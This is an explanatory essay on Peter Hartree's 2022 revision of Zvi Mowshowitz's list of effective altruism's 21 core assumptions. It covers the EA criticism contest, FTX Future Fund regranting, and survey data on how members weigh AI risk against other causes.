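# Peter Hartree's 2022 list of effective altruism's core assumptions

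## The critical list that Hartree set out to correct

On 29 July 2022, Peter Hartree posted *Some core assumptions of effective altruism, according to me*, a list of 21 assumptions on which he thinks effective altruism rests. Effective altruism (EA) is a set of ideas, and a community of people, that aims to use evidence and reasoning to help others as much as possible with the resources at hand. The post appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, the community's main discussion site. It revised a critical list of the movement's assumptions that Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who posts as "Zvi", had published two weeks earlier. Hartree thought much of that list lay "somewhere between 'a bit off' and 'clearly inaccurate'", and he spent three to four hours editing it. He kept the order and the division into 21 points, rewrote most of the entries, and reprinted the original in an appendix. He called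 his version "somewhat aspirational", but he also thought it described effective altruism as it stood more accurately than the original did. He spoke only for himself and did not mean the list to be complete.

According to Giving What We Can's *What is effective altruism?*, people from that organisation and from 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, coined the term in 2012 when they founded the Centre for Effective Altruism. Giving What We Can divides the idea into two parts, working out how to do the most good with limited resources and then acting on the answer. *Find the best ways to help others*, on the movement's own website, presents effective altruism as both a philosophy and a movement, a global network of people who put the ideas into practice. Both lists cover the philosophy and the movement, with some entries about what is good or right and others about how people in the movement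 behave.

Hartree knew those people well. On the forum, where he posts as peterhartree, he says he worked for 80,000 Hours in 2014–15 and from 2017 to 2021, on web development, product management and strategy. He is now founder and chief executive of TYPE III AUDIO, a narration company that grew out of a 2022 project to record the philosopher Nick Bostrom's papers, according to its *About us* page. Much of what it narrates is about AI, including the Center for AI Safety's AI Safety Newsletter and the work of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The company has also made a podcast of Mowshowitz's newsletter, which Hartree counts among his most useful regular sources.

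### A prize for criticism

Mowshowitz wrote his list as part of a complaint about a contest. On 1 June 2022, *Announcing a contest* (Vaintrob, Moorhouse and Monrad, 2022) offered $100,000 for writing that engaged critically with the theory or work of effective altruism. Winners would get $20,000, runners-up $5,000 and honourable mentions $1,000. The organisers offered a further $100,000 for anything likely to cause "a very significant course adjustment". The money came from a program of the FTX Future Fund, the philanthropic arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was a major donor to the movement.

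Vaintrob and colleagues thought that people produce too little good criticism relative to its value. They thought criticism matters especially for nonprofits, which lack market signals such as prices and profit. An unprofitable company eventually fails, but a charity can keep raising money even if it doesn't achieve its goals. They also feared that members of a growing movement would defer to one another too much, and quoted the philosopher William MacAskill, who had warned of a club in which people have to hold certain beliefs to get funding.

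The judges were to ask how far an entry had changed their minds "about something important". Vaintrob and colleagues also wanted entries to be critical, important, constructive and action-relevant, transparent and legible, aware of existing replies, novel, and focused. They suggested seven formats, including fact checking, evaluating organisations, and "red teaming", which means trying to find the strongest reasonable case against something. The panel had thirteen members, including the three organisers. Four of the thirteen worked for the Centre for Effective Altruism or sat on its board.

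### Mowshowitz's complaint

Mowshowitz objected on Twitter within days. *Transcript of a Twitter discussion on EA from June 2022* (2022) records the exchange, in which one participant said that critics who write on the judges' schedule are more likely to share the movement's basic assumptions and adjust details. Mowshowitz published his full case on 14 July.

He was also glad that the contest existed and that it paid well, but he objected that the organisers took a whole framework for granted. He argued that people in effective altruism want criticism of their tactics, and mostly of their strategy, provided the critic stays inside the framework. When a critic steps outside it, they treat the disagreement as an error. He did not think the organisers intended this. He also conceded that a literal reader could deny each instance of it, because his claim was about what a would-be critic picks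 up from the tone of an announcement. So he went through the announcement almost phrase by phrase.

Mowshowitz argued that if the aim is to change minds, the judges need only ask whether their minds changed. The seven virtues may help a writer do that, but scoring them separately starts to resemble a teacher docking marks for font size and margins when she wanted a good essay. He liked the constructiveness criterion least, because a red team's job is to find out where a plan will fail, not to repair it. If people may report a problem only when they bring a solution, many problems will go unreported, especially those whose solution is to abandon the plan. He also criticised the definition of "important", which the organisers had tied to the ability to do the most good "as a movement". Someone who doubts that "do the most good" is the right way to think about goodness, or who thinks people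 could achieve more outside the movement, has to argue against the definition before their criticism can count as important.

His best evidence is probably the list of formats, most of which suit checks of a particular model, citation or organisation. Someone with a basic disagreement could present it as confusion, or translate someone else's criticism for an EA audience, but neither is a natural way to tell people that their foundations are wrong. Red teaming comes closest, and Vaintrob and colleagues did define it to include challenges to "ideas and assumptions".

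They also explicitly asked for philosophical critiques, pointed entrants to a classification of critiques that listed moral questions first, and told newcomers that broad criticism was welcome. In the same sentence, however, they added that focused critiques from a person's own field were especially likely to be new. The rules excluded nobody, and Mowshowitz never said they did, but he described a push toward narrower work that can be found in the announcement.

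It is much less clear whether such a push is the usual failing of organisations. The blogger Scott Alexander had argued the reverse, that organisations welcome sweeping attacks on their paradigm to fend off specific ones. In an episode of the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022) from 29 July, the day of Hartree's post, Alexander said he had expected somebody to write the opposite article, and that Mowshowitz then more or less did. Alexander and Mowshowitz were both generalising from experience.

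### The 21 points

The list takes up a small part of a long essay. Mowshowitz offered it as a sketch of the framework the organisers were taking for granted, and he said the rest of his argument did not depend on the exact points or their wording. He did not group the points, but they fall into roughly five subjects.

A few of the points concern what has value. Point 1 is utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being, counting everyone's equally. Mowshowitz added that "alternatives are considered at best to be mistakes". Point 2 is "Suffering is The Bad. Happiness/pleasure is The Good." Point 16 is that existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of most of humanity's future potential, is bad.

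Other points describe a way of reasoning. Scope sensitivity, point 5, means valuing a benefit in proportion to the number of individuals who receive it, or in Mowshowitz's words, "two are twice as good as one". Effectiveness, point 7, means doing what works. Modesty, point 15, combines trust in consensus with the idea that a person can safely ignore any topic that already gets plenty of attention.

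A third batch sets out what individuals owe, in more demanding terms: people should plan their lives around their impact, they owe the future "quite a lot, arguably everything", and they should not value themselves or their families above others. The next points cover the movement as an institution, including its grant applications, recruiting and concern for its reputation. The rest describe how members judge people and ideas, and include the most barbed entries: that failing to live up to the list is morally bad and "sort of like murder" (point 18), that many members treat anyone who is not vegan as non-serious or even evil (19), and that things outside the framework have no value (21). Point 20, "Grace", softens this a little by allowing that nobody can live up to the whole list.

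Mowshowitz then gave his own view of the points on his list. He called himself a fan of four and disagreed strongly with thirteen. On the other four, he differed over magnitude or practical usefulness, wanting more of what each point called for than most people do, but less than effective altruists do.

| Subject | Fan of | Differs on degree | Strongly disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| What has value | 16 Existential Risk | | 1 Utilitarianism, 2 Importance of Suffering |
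| How to reason | 5 Scope Sensitivity, 7 Effectiveness | 3 Quantification | 15 Modesty |
| What individuals owe | | 6 Intentionality, 9 Obligation | 8 Altruism, 11 Selflessness, 17 Sacrifice |
| The movement as an institution | | 12 Self-Recommending | 4 Bureaucracy, 10 Coordination, 13 Evangelicalism, 14 Reputation |
| How members judge people and ideas | 20 Grace | | 18 Judgment, 19 Veganism, 21 Totalization |

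So he shares the movement's alarm about existential risk and its insistence on multiplying and on results. He endorses nothing in the list about personal duty or the movement as an institution. He supports point 20 only conditionally, writing that anyone who means to follow the rest of the list really needs it.

Mowshowitz mostly left the thirteen disagreements unexplained, and a commenter on the forum complained that it felt lazy to reject a principle, such as acting selflessly to do good, without giving a reason. Mowshowitz answered that he would never have finished the essay if he had defended every disagreement, and that doing so would have taken over the discussion. He did explain a little more about altruism. Another commenter had guessed that he was thinking of markets, where a founder like Jeff Bezos can make millions of people better off while trying to get rich. Mowshowitz said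 that was close, but that his point was wider. He regards competition, and people's preference for what is near to them, as useful features of the world rather than defects for selfless people to overcome. His disagreement therefore covers several entries, including altruism, selflessness and coordination.

Mowshowitz had noticed this overlap himself. He reasoned that if he disagreed with so many points, the list was probably dividing the subject in the wrong places, and many of its entries were examples of something more basic. He thought a shorter list should be possible and was confident that it would start with utilitarianism. He left writing it for another day, calling it a harder topic, and said he didn't feel he had permission to write at that level or expect to do it well.

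The inference is plausible but loose. Utilitarianism might well explain the entries on suffering and selflessness, but it is hard to see how it would lead anyone to distribute money through grant applications, and a utilitarian could easily oppose the practice. Either way, Hartree edited, point by point, a list that its own author thought badly divided. And since Mowshowitz's case against the contest did not depend on the list's wording, Hartree could be right about every entry without refuting that case.

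### What became of the essay

The organisers announced the results on 1 October 2022, a date recorded on the EA Forum's *Criticism and Red Teaming Contest* (2022) page. They had received 341 entries and gave $120,000 to 31 of them. Mowshowitz won an honourable mention, worth $1,000. The judges liked the 21 assumptions as a starting point for discussion, though many of them disagreed with the list. One judge, in *What I learned from the criticism contest*, put the essay among the top posts he disagreed with and found "only two errors" in the list. (Hartree's post carried the contest's tag too, and had 91 points and nine comments on the EA Forum page.)

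The results give Mowshowitz's complaint some support. The judges faulted his essay for being long and convoluted, and for lacking concrete recommendations that many effective altruists would find actionable, a standard he had attacked. One judge also suspected that the more an entry criticised the movement's foundations, the less likely it was to make crisp recommendations. If so, a judge who rewards action-relevance will mark down fundamental criticism without meaning to.

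But the panel gave one of the top prizes, $20,000, to Lukas Gloor for a foundational paper that rebuilds population ethics without any account of the objective good. The other top prizes fit Mowshowitz's prediction better, going to reviews of the charity evaluator GiveWell's cost-effectiveness model and of a well-known forecast of AI progress. Nobody received the extra $100,000.

Mowshowitz later wrote on the forum LessWrong that the essay was largely a failed experiment. He had enjoyed writing it, and the lesser prize had in a sense proved his point. But he did not think he had changed minds, and he would not bother to write it again. He still considered the central idea important.

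A reader disagreed and told him that the essay had aged incredibly well. FTX, the source of the prize money, had collapsed in November 2022, weeks after the results. The reader said that a contest for finding the movement's errors had done nothing to prevent the collapse, and that the top prizes had gone to incremental suggestions while the judges ignored an entry about the conflicts of interest that came with Bankman-Fried's donations. The praise for the essay's foresight is generous, because although Mowshowitz had warned that insiders who hand out money and status will leave their own framework unquestioned, none of his 21 points concerns dependence on a single donor. "Ignored" is also a little strong, since the conflict-of-interest entry won no prize but one of the judges publicly recommended it when the results came out.

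## What Hartree's 21 assumptions say

Hartree mostly added limits to Mowshowitz's claims. Where Mowshowitz wrote that effective altruists hold something without exception, Hartree tends to write that it holds often, in some fields, or for the share of a person's life set aside for doing good. He reversed a few points and left the wording of two others (12 and 20) unchanged.

Item 19 quotes Mowshowitz's claim that many effective altruists treat anyone who is not vegan as "non-serious (or even evil)". Hartree disagrees with the claim and crossed it out, but plain-text copies of the post lose the strikethrough, so he appears to endorse it. In a footnote he calls Mowshowitz "wildly off", because the description did not match his experience of the community in Britain and a couple of people who knew the American groups better didn't recognise it either. That is a small sample, and one commenter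 under Mowshowitz's *Criticism of EA Criticism Contest* (2022) did report pressure of this kind, though only from a small fraction of members. Hartree did not write a replacement for the item.

The table sets eight of the larger changes beside the points they replace.

| Item | Mowshowitz's version | Hartree's version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alternatives to utilitarianism are at best mistakes | Utilitarianism is useful and underrated, but other theories deserve serious weight |
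| 3 | Emphasis on what people can see and measure | Explicit models, including speculative ones |
| 4 | Money moves through organisational grants and applications | A few large funders for big sums, many individuals for small ones |
| 6 | Plan your life around its impact | Give some part of your resources, preferably 10% or more |
| 11 | Don't value yourself, locals or family above others | Everyone's welfare counts equally in principle, which is compatible with favouring family in practice |
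| 15 | Trust consensus and ignore topics that already get attention | Trust good institutions at first, but look for what they miss |
| 18 | Failing to live up to the list is morally bad | Praise people who act on the list and rarely blame those who don't |
| 21 | Things outside the framework have no value | Nobody has to commit most of their life to the movement |

### Moral theory

Hartree calls item 1 "two-thirds utilitarianism" and doesn't explain the fraction. He thinks other moral theories deserve serious weight, partly because of moral uncertainty (nobody knows for sure which theory is right). He also thinks people shouldn't reason like utilitarians most of the time, because virtue ethics, common-sense ethics or deontology (the ethics of duties and rules) often helps more in daily life. Only the point about uncertainty really departs from Mowshowitz's version. A strict utilitarian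 could accept the point about daily life, since keeping promises by habit may well produce more well-being than calculating each time.

Item 2 revises Mowshowitz's claim that suffering is "The Bad" and happiness or pleasure "The Good", a wording that leaves room for nothing else. Hartree writes only that suffering is bad and happiness good, all else equal, so a person can agree with him and also value knowledge or beauty. He adds that reducing suffering may matter more than increasing happiness. It may also be easier, he writes, though he calls this "not obvious".

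Mowshowitz's points 8 and 11 were about selflessness. Hartree turned both into points about impartiality, which means counting the welfare of similar beings equally. Item 8 is now about how to compare options and no longer about motives. In Hartree's version, one of the best ways to do good is to think impartially when deciding how to spend one's "altruistic resources". His reason is that few people do so, which leaves unusually good opportunities for those who do. Someone can be impartial about those resources without being impartial in the rest of their life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a parent who is impartial between her own children but prefers them to other people's, and who is also impartial, in a quite different way, between candidates for a job.

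Item 11 is more ambitious. From "the perspective of the universe", Hartree writes, nobody's welfare matters more than that of other similar moral patients (beings whose welfare counts morally), wherever and whenever they live. MacAskill (2019) gives a precise version of this idea in *Defining Effective Altruism*. Two worlds containing the same finite set of people are equally good if the people in one can be paired one-to-one with the people in the other so that both members of each pair are exactly as well off. For example, if Ann's well-being is 10 and Ben's is 3, swapping their levels makes the world neither better nor worse, but this doesn't imply anything about what Ann should do.

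### From a theory of value to advice

When Hartree first posted the list, he said that the perspective in item 11 is compatible with valuing yourself and your family more in practice, but he gave no separate argument for this. After a couple of people asked him about it, he added an appendix on 16 August 2022, titled "Theory of value does not determine normative ethics".

A theory of value, or axiology, is an account of what is good or bad in itself. Hartree argues that people cannot derive advice from it alone. They also need a normative theory, which is an account of how people should act, and many facts about the world. He treats what is ultimately valuable, how humans should behave, and which patterns of praise and blame would have good consequences as separate questions.

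People with the same theory of value can still disagree about what to do. Suppose a father has £300 to spare. He can pay for his daughter's school trip, or he can give the money to a charity that would do more good for a stranger's child. He believes that the two children's welfare counts equally. If he also believes that each choice should produce as much well-being as possible, he gives the money away. But he might instead believe that people should follow whatever habits produce the most well-being over a lifetime. If children do badly when their parents give them no priority over strangers, he should then pay for the trip, and perhaps give a fixed share of his income to strangers. Or he might think that parents owe their own children more, even if this produces less well-being overall.

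Hartree's own example contrasts the philosopher Peter Singer with the economist Tyler Cowen. Both start from an impartial theory of value, though Hartree notes that Cowen does so only sometimes. Cowen takes the constraints of human nature more seriously than Singer does. He thinks the norms with the best consequences for humans are not very far from the ones people already have. Hartree believes that utilitarians usually reason like Cowen, at least in particular cases, and that even Singer does so to some degree.

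It seems right that a ban on favouring one's family does not follow from an impartial theory of value alone. But Mowshowitz had claimed that effective altruists accept such a ban, and they might accept it for other reasons. The father also cannot learn from the appendix how much he may spend on his daughter before strangers have a claim on the money, since it is consistent with both a demanding answer and a lenient one. And any defence like Cowen's depends on facts about human nature, for which Hartree offers no evidence. If parents could give far more to strangers without their children suffering, the case for the school trip would weaken.

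All this assumes that an impartial theory of value makes sense. Hartree names one philosopher who denied this, Bernard Williams. In *The Human Prejudice* (2006), Williams argued that there is no cosmic point of view from which human beings could matter either a lot or a little. We have only our own point of view, from which humans matter more *to us*, and we can act on that without claiming that they matter more absolutely. For Williams, the fact that people are trapped in a burning building is reason enough to mobilise a rescue.

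Critics such as Singer call this a prejudice like racism and would instead consider each individual's traits, such as self-awareness. Williams replied that racists who had to justify themselves made further, false claims about the people they mistreated, whereas "it's a human being" works as a reason on its own. The philosopher Julian Savulescu thinks Williams underestimates the similarity to racism. *A Sensible Speciesism?* (Grau 2016) defends Williams against both Singer and Savulescu.

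Williams also wrote an essay on the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick called *The point of view of the universe* (2009), and Hartree's item 11 uses nearly the same phrase. If Williams is right, the father doesn't need to justify his daughter's school trip in terms of impartial value, because there is no such value. Still, a theory of value limited to humans could count all humans equally, so *The Human Prejudice* doesn't by itself justify putting family first. Hartree takes Williams seriously, and in a separate introduction to his thought, *Bernard Williams*, he writes that the philosopher Derek Parfit was correct to do the same. In the appendix, though, he gives Williams only two sentences and doesn't reply to him.

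### Demands on the person

Hartree cuts back most of the demands that Mowshowitz described. In item 6, he writes that people lucky enough to have freedom, security and good health should use some of their time and money to help others as much as possible. They decide what share, and he encourages at least 10%. In item 9, he drops the debt to the future that Mowshowitz mentioned and writes that some people help others for the joy of it and some because they feel obliged to.

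The movement contains both camps. MacAskill cites a 2017 survey of 1,843 members in which 56.5% thought of effective altruism more as a moral duty or obligation and 37.7% as an opportunity, with no option for "both". But Hartree's two items are in some tension, because he titles item 6 "Duty of privilege", and someone who sees altruism purely as an opportunity does not accept such a duty.

In item 17 Hartree values personal sacrifice for what it achieves, such as setting an inspiring example, and gives it little or no value for its own sake. He writes that what matters most is "the future consequences of your actions". That is closer to consequentialism, the family of views on which consequences alone make an act right or wrong, than a reader of item 1 would expect. He takes a similar approach to blame in item 18. He wants praise and rewards for people who act on the assumptions, or who criticise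 and improve them, but thinks that condemning everyone else is usually unhelpful and that blame should largely follow common-sense morality. He keeps Mowshowitz's wording for item 20, on which nobody can fully live up to the list, but this matters less here because Hartree's list is much easier to live up to than Mowshowitz's.

In item 21, Mowshowitz's "totalization" means that members see no value in anything outside the framework, but Hartree's reply is about how much commitment the movement asks for. He denies that it asks people for most or all of their lives, and points out that members take breaks and often put their families or their own well-being first, although many do change careers or move to a new city. Someone could give 5% of their income, spend every weekend with their children, and still believe that only what the framework counts has value. So Hartree's item 21 doesn't contradict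 Mowshowitz's, though his items 1 and 2 come closer to doing so. Hartree concedes that some people still see the community as totalising even after they become quite involved, but he regards this as mainly a communication problem, which EA groups should fix.

### "Do the most good"

Hartree thinks one big cause of that impression is the way people in the movement talk about maximising. His hunch was that the slogan "do the most good" had been a mistake on balance. Taken literally, it sets no limit on giving, because however much a person gives, they could usually do more good by giving more. He prefers MacAskill's definition, in which effective altruists use evidence and careful reasoning to find out "how to maximize the good with a given unit of resources". Under this definition, the amount is decided first. A woman who has decided to give £500 a year can ask where it would do the most good,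 and the definition doesn't imply that she should give £600.

MacAskill deliberately left any demand for sacrifice out of his definition. He considered and rejected a version that would require everyone to devote at least 10% of their money or time. He argued that most plausible moral views allow that there is some reason to promote well-being, while claims about how much people owe are far more controversial. In a 2015 survey of the movement's leaders, 80% also thought that the definition should have no sacrifice component. Hartree therefore goes further than the definition he recommends when he says in item 6 that fortunate people should give something.

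Hartree's quotation also stops early. The rest of MacAskill's sentence tentatively interprets "the good" in impartial and welfarist terms, so that doing good means promoting well-being, with everyone's counting equally. A further clause covers using the findings to try to improve the world. MacAskill argues that if any view of the good were allowed, white supremacists could count as practising effective altruism. His interpretation rules out views on which the well-being of one's compatriots counts for more, or on which art or biodiversity has value in itself. He calls it a working assumption and would revise it if people in the movement came to think that the best way to do good might well involve other kinds of value. But it is a substantive assumption, and omitting it makes effective altruism look more neutral about values than MacAskill intended.

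Mowshowitz had anticipated the appeal to a fixed budget. He considered adding "with the resources I choose to give" to the question, and wrote that the contradictions of this version never sit well, though he thought the same of almost every other value system. A fixed budget also doesn't answer his broader doubts about the slogan.

### Methods of reasoning

Hartree replaces Mowshowitz's emphasis on measurement with an emphasis on explicit models, which he contrasts with compelling stories. In global health, careful measurement and testing can teach people a lot. In other areas, such as the existential risks that humans create, he thinks people have to rely on speculative models that draw on historical trends, evolutionary theory and first principles, and "should not be afraid to bet heavily" on them. This is a fair correction, because a movement that cared only about measurement would hardly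 work on catastrophes that have never happened. But it doesn't fully answer Mowshowitz, who argued elsewhere in his essay that once people list considerations and assign numbers to them, they discard or underrate whatever they can't express that way. People can make that mistake with a speculative model as easily as with a field trial.

Hartree didn't change the substance of items 5 and 7, both of which Mowshowitz already liked. On scope sensitivity, Hartree keeps the slogan "shut up and multiply" and adds that preventing 100 people from going blind is 100 times better than preventing one. He also writes that COVID vaccine challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers, should have started in January 2020. The blindness example is plain multiplication, but a person can accept that reasoning and still have doubts about infecting volunteers with a new disease. Hartree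 gives no argument for the trials.

In item 7, Hartree removes Mowshowitz's line about cutting the enemy, by which Mowshowitz meant achieving the purpose at hand. He recommends feedback, learning and intellectual virtues such as quickly updating when wrong. The addition is slightly awkward, because Mowshowitz had objected to the contest's judges scoring virtues at all.

### The movement as an institution

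Hartree moves considerably closer to Mowshowitz's opinions on two points. In item 10, he writes that cooperation is only "sometimes" more effective than competition, especially among people who share values. He also writes that many things that can be a for-profit business probably should be one. He cites incentives, feedback loops and public choice theory, the branch of economics that studies how self-interest shapes political decisions.

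In item 15, Hartree recommends trusting reputable experts and institutions as a starting point, but lists reasons for caution, including poor records of prediction, bad incentives in academia and research that doesn't replicate. He concludes that people may find huge opportunities in areas that existing groups seem to have covered. This is nearly the reverse of Mowshowitz's point 15, in which effective altruists ignore such areas. Mowshowitz would probably prefer Hartree's version, since he describes himself as sceptical of arguments for modesty.

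Growth and reputation both remain on the list, with qualifications. Hartree thinks it good for the movement to gain people, money, connections and influence, but adds that members disagree about how big it should get and how fast, and that several of its central features probably don't "scale gracefully" to all audiences. The same phrase appears in *Tyler on effective altruism*, his thread on a talk Cowen gave in December 2022, alongside the question of what the "stupider" version of the movement's ideas would look like. Mowshowitz had written that effective altruists largely optimise for reputation. Hartree treats reputation as a means to the movement's success, and therefore as one of several reasons to communicate carefully and cooperate with other groups. He adds that there are strong instrumental arguments for virtues like integrity, meaning arguments based on what such virtues achieve.

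Hartree kept item 12, belief in the movement and its methods, and noted in a footnote that most movements probably involve this. He wrote that Mowshowitz may have meant excessive faith in particular methods, but that the commitment to whatever works is more fundamental. Mowshowitz also seems to have had in mind insiders who hand out money and status, which he warned about under the term "self-recommendations". A commitment to whatever works offers little protection if the same insiders judge what has worked.

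### What became of the funding claim

Item 4, on sources of funding, was out of date within four months. Hartree accepted that anyone who wanted more than $1 million would probably have to apply to one of a few large funders. He wrote that small or new projects had many possible sources, including more than 50 individuals who could approve funding "with very little constraint from other parties". He explained in a footnote that this number had risen a lot in 2022 because of the FTX Future Fund's regranting programme.

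In regranting, a large funder gives other people budgets to hand out. The fund had invited a first group of 21 people when leopold and Beckstead (2022) announced *The Future Fund's Regranting Program* on 28 February. By the summer, more than 100 people had budgets, and the fund had set aside over $100 million for a six-month trial. Most budgets were closer to $100,000 than to the maximum of a few million. In *Future Fund June 2022 Update*, Beckstead, leopold and colleagues (2022) reported 168 grants and investments worth about $31 million. One of them was the prize money for the criticism contest.

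Hartree's count was therefore cautious, if anything, but "very little constraint" needs qualifying. Regrantors submitted recommendations, which the fund's staff expected to approve but first screened for possible harms, conflicts of interest and effects on the community, usually answering within 72 hours. Beckstead and colleagues acknowledged that more than half of the regrantors had not yet made a grant; 11 large grants accounted for $23 million of the total. More importantly, the regrantors' money all came from the same source, so spreading out the decisions did not reduce the risk of losing the funder.

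The Future Fund's team resigned on Thursday 10 November, as FTX collapsed. They wrote in an open letter that they were "devastated" that the fund apparently would not be able to honour many grants it had committed to (Fortune, *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit*, 2022).

Regranting survived on a much smaller scale. Manifund, a funding platform, has run an AI safety regranting programme every year since 2023. Its 13 regrantors gave away $2 million in 2025, and Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* puts the total regranting budget to date at $5.2 million, about a twentieth of what the Future Fund had set aside for six months. Manifund's running tally, *Where regrantors give*, lists 22 regrantors and 201 projects they have backed. Manifund argues that small early grants can matter a great deal. Its main example is the $143,000 that four regrantors gave in 2023 to start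 Timaeus, an AI safety group that later merged with another organisation and received a $160 million grant.

Hartree's remark about large grants has held up better. Coefficient Giving, the movement's biggest funder, was called Open Philanthropy until 2025. It directed over $1 billion that year, more than ever before, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). In *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* (2026), Jack Lewars compares its position to a monopsony, a market with a single buyer. He argues that if it dropped a grantee, often no other funder could take over as the main source of support, and he has sat in strategy meetings where organisations asked what Coefficient Giving would think. Lewars advises large donors and manages his own fund, and he tells readers to discount his argument accordingly.

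## How the assumptions bear on cause priorities and AI risk

Hartree does not rank causes or explain how AI could lead to a catastrophe. He mentions AI once, in item 16, next to biotechnology. Most of his other examples of problems worth working on, such as blindness and COVID vaccines, come from health. So a donor choosing between a malaria charity and AI safety (work to stop AI from causing serious harm) would have to do most of the comparison alone. People in the movement call comparing problems to decide which should get more money and work "cause prioritization."

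Item 16 does contain an argument, though. Mowshowitz's version had only been a claim about value, that wiping out all value in the universe is "really, really bad". Hartree replaced it with three premises and a conclusion:

1. The future could contain an immense amount of value, very little, or an immense amount of disvalue.
2. Most people who have looked into it put the chance of an existential catastrophe before 2100 above 1%, largely because of new technologies.
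3. Few people are trying to understand and reduce these risks.
4. Therefore this is "one of the most promising areas to focus on".

The conclusion is fairly modest because it concerns existential risk as a whole, so someone could accept all of the assumptions and work on pandemics. The 1% figure covers every cause of catastrophe combined and doesn't show how much of the risk comes from AI.

The figure also reflects people's opinions, so using it to estimate the actual risk requires trusting those who have looked into it. In item 15, Hartree warns that many experts have "terrible track records of prediction". Selection also skews their views, since people who consider a risk negligible rarely spend years studying it.

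The future could also contain immense disvalue. If it will probably be bad on balance, preventing extinction might just prolong it. Hartree presumably thinks people can steer towards better futures, which would make the work worthwhile either way, but he doesn't say so explicitly.

### An illustrative sum

Items 3 and 5 help explain why someone who accepts item 16 might give it a lot of weight. Item 3 allows for a figure like 1%, which has to come from a speculative model because there are no past human extinctions to count. Item 5, scope sensitivity, is the reason to multiply that figure by the number of people at stake.

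The numbers here are illustrative and are not Hartree's. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a catastrophe that kills all 8 billion people alive at the time, which means 80 million expected deaths. A project that cuts the risk by one part in ten thousand, from 1% to 0.9999%, saves 8,000 expected lives. A charity that saves a life for $5,000 would need $40 million to save as many, so the project is the better buy if it costs less than that.

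So far the sum leaves out everyone who would have lived after the catastrophe, but items 8 and 11 bring them in. According to item 11, when people live makes no difference to how much their welfare matters. In item 8, Hartree says that a zero discount rate for welfare "probably implies" that people gravely neglect the interests of far-future generations. A discount rate is how much less a benefit counts for each year it is delayed. At 1% a year, a benefit 500 years away counts for about 1/145 as much as the same benefit today, and at zero it counts in full.

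Suppose 800 billion more people will live if humanity survives. With no discounting, the same project adds 800,000 expected future lives, a hundred times as many as it saves among people alive at the time. But item 11 is only about how much people's welfare matters given that they exist. Philosophers who accept it still disagree about whether it is a loss if those future people never exist.

The table returns to the version without later generations and varies two of its inputs.

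| Chance of the catastrophe | Share of the risk removed | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 8,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 10,000 | 80,000 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 10,000 | 800 |
| 1% | 1 in 10 million | 8 |

Because the result is a product, a tenfold error in any input makes a tenfold error in the answer. Some inputs are more uncertain than others. Demographers know the world's population quite well, but serious estimates of the risk from AI differ more than a hundredfold. The share of the risk that a given project removes is probably the least certain input. Few people can intuitively tell one in ten thousand from one in ten million. A project could even increase the risk, for example if safety research makes AI systems more useful and so speeds up their development.

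That last input, how much progress extra work would make on a problem, is usually called tractability, and item 16 doesn't mention it. The closest Hartree comes is item 7, on doing what works and seeking feedback. But feedback is scarce here, because nobody can observe whether a catastrophe would have happened without a given project.

The calculation also depends on risk neutrality, which means ranking options by expected value alone. The project's "8,000 expected lives" means a one-in-a-million chance of saving 8 billion people, and otherwise it saves nobody. If the alternative were a charity certain to save 7,000 people, a risk-neutral donor would still pick the project, but many thoughtful people would pick the charity.

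Scope sensitivity implies that saving 8 billion people is 8 billion times as good as saving one, but it doesn't imply that a one-in-a-million chance of saving 8 billion is as good as saving 8,000 people for certain. That requires a further premise, that the value of an outcome should be multiplied by its probability. Hartree comes close to this premise when he advises people to bet heavily on speculative models, but someone can trust a model completely and still be unwilling to bet at the odds it gives. "Shut up and multiply" may be meant to cover probabilities as well as numbers of people.

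### Whether members accept the missing premises

The movement is split on risk neutrality. The EA Survey, which polls people involved in effective altruism, first asked about it in late 2022, and about 3,000 people rated causes in the same survey. Jamie Elsey and David Moss (2024), in *EA Survey*, reported that 37% of respondents endorsed being roughly risk-neutral even if this raised the odds of having no impact, while 41% disagreed. Yet 66% were comfortable supporting interventions with a low probability of success and a high impact. This suggests that many members would support a long shot without accepting that expected value alone should decide which interventions to support.

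Respondents were also divided over longtermism, the view that effects on the very long-term future matter most, or nearly most, when deciding how to do good. In the survey, 46% agreed that such effects are "the most important consideration" and 37% disagreed. The answers formed two peaks, which suggests two opposing camps.

Elsey and Moss then checked whether these ideas correlated with people's cause priorities. They averaged each respondent's answers on longtermism, risk neutrality, low-probability interventions and the claim that most of the future's expected value lies in the experiences of digital minds or other nonbiological beings. They compared this average with how much higher the respondent rated longtermist causes, such as AI risk, than near-term ones, such as global poverty. The correlation was .55, so the average accounted for about 30% of the variation in priorities.

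That is a strong relationship for a survey of attitudes, and it fits with people reasoning roughly as in the sum. But it doesn't show that the ideas cause the priorities. A machine learning student might worry about AI first and pick up longtermism later from colleagues. Involvement in the movement could also explain both the ideas and the priorities, since highly engaged members agreed more with the ideas and gave AI risk higher ratings.

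Some of the results don't fit the longtermist route. The four ideas were much less closely related to support for work on biosecurity and nuclear security than to support for work on AI. And 63.6% of respondents gave their highest rating to a cause that the survey classed as longtermist, although only 46% agreed with longtermism. Even if every longtermist was among them, about one respondent in six must have rated such a cause highest for some other reason. An obvious possibility is the smaller version of the sum, which leaves out later generations, since people can fear a pandemic or an AI disaster in the next thirty years without considering anyone born centuries from now.

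Two years later, AI and global health had nearly equal support. Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* summarises the 2024 survey, which had roughly 1,850 respondents. Around 70% rated AI risks a top or near-top priority, and around 70% said the same of global health and poverty, though AI was slightly more likely to be the single top cause. Asked to divide the movement's resources, respondents gave an average of 35.0% to longtermist causes, 36.6% to near-term causes that help humans, and 24.3% to animals. Highly engaged respondents gave 38.9% to longtermist causes and 29.6% to near-term human ones. Hartree's phrase "one of the most promising areas" describes these results rather well, and probably better than a firm ranking with AI at the top.

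### The dispute over introductions

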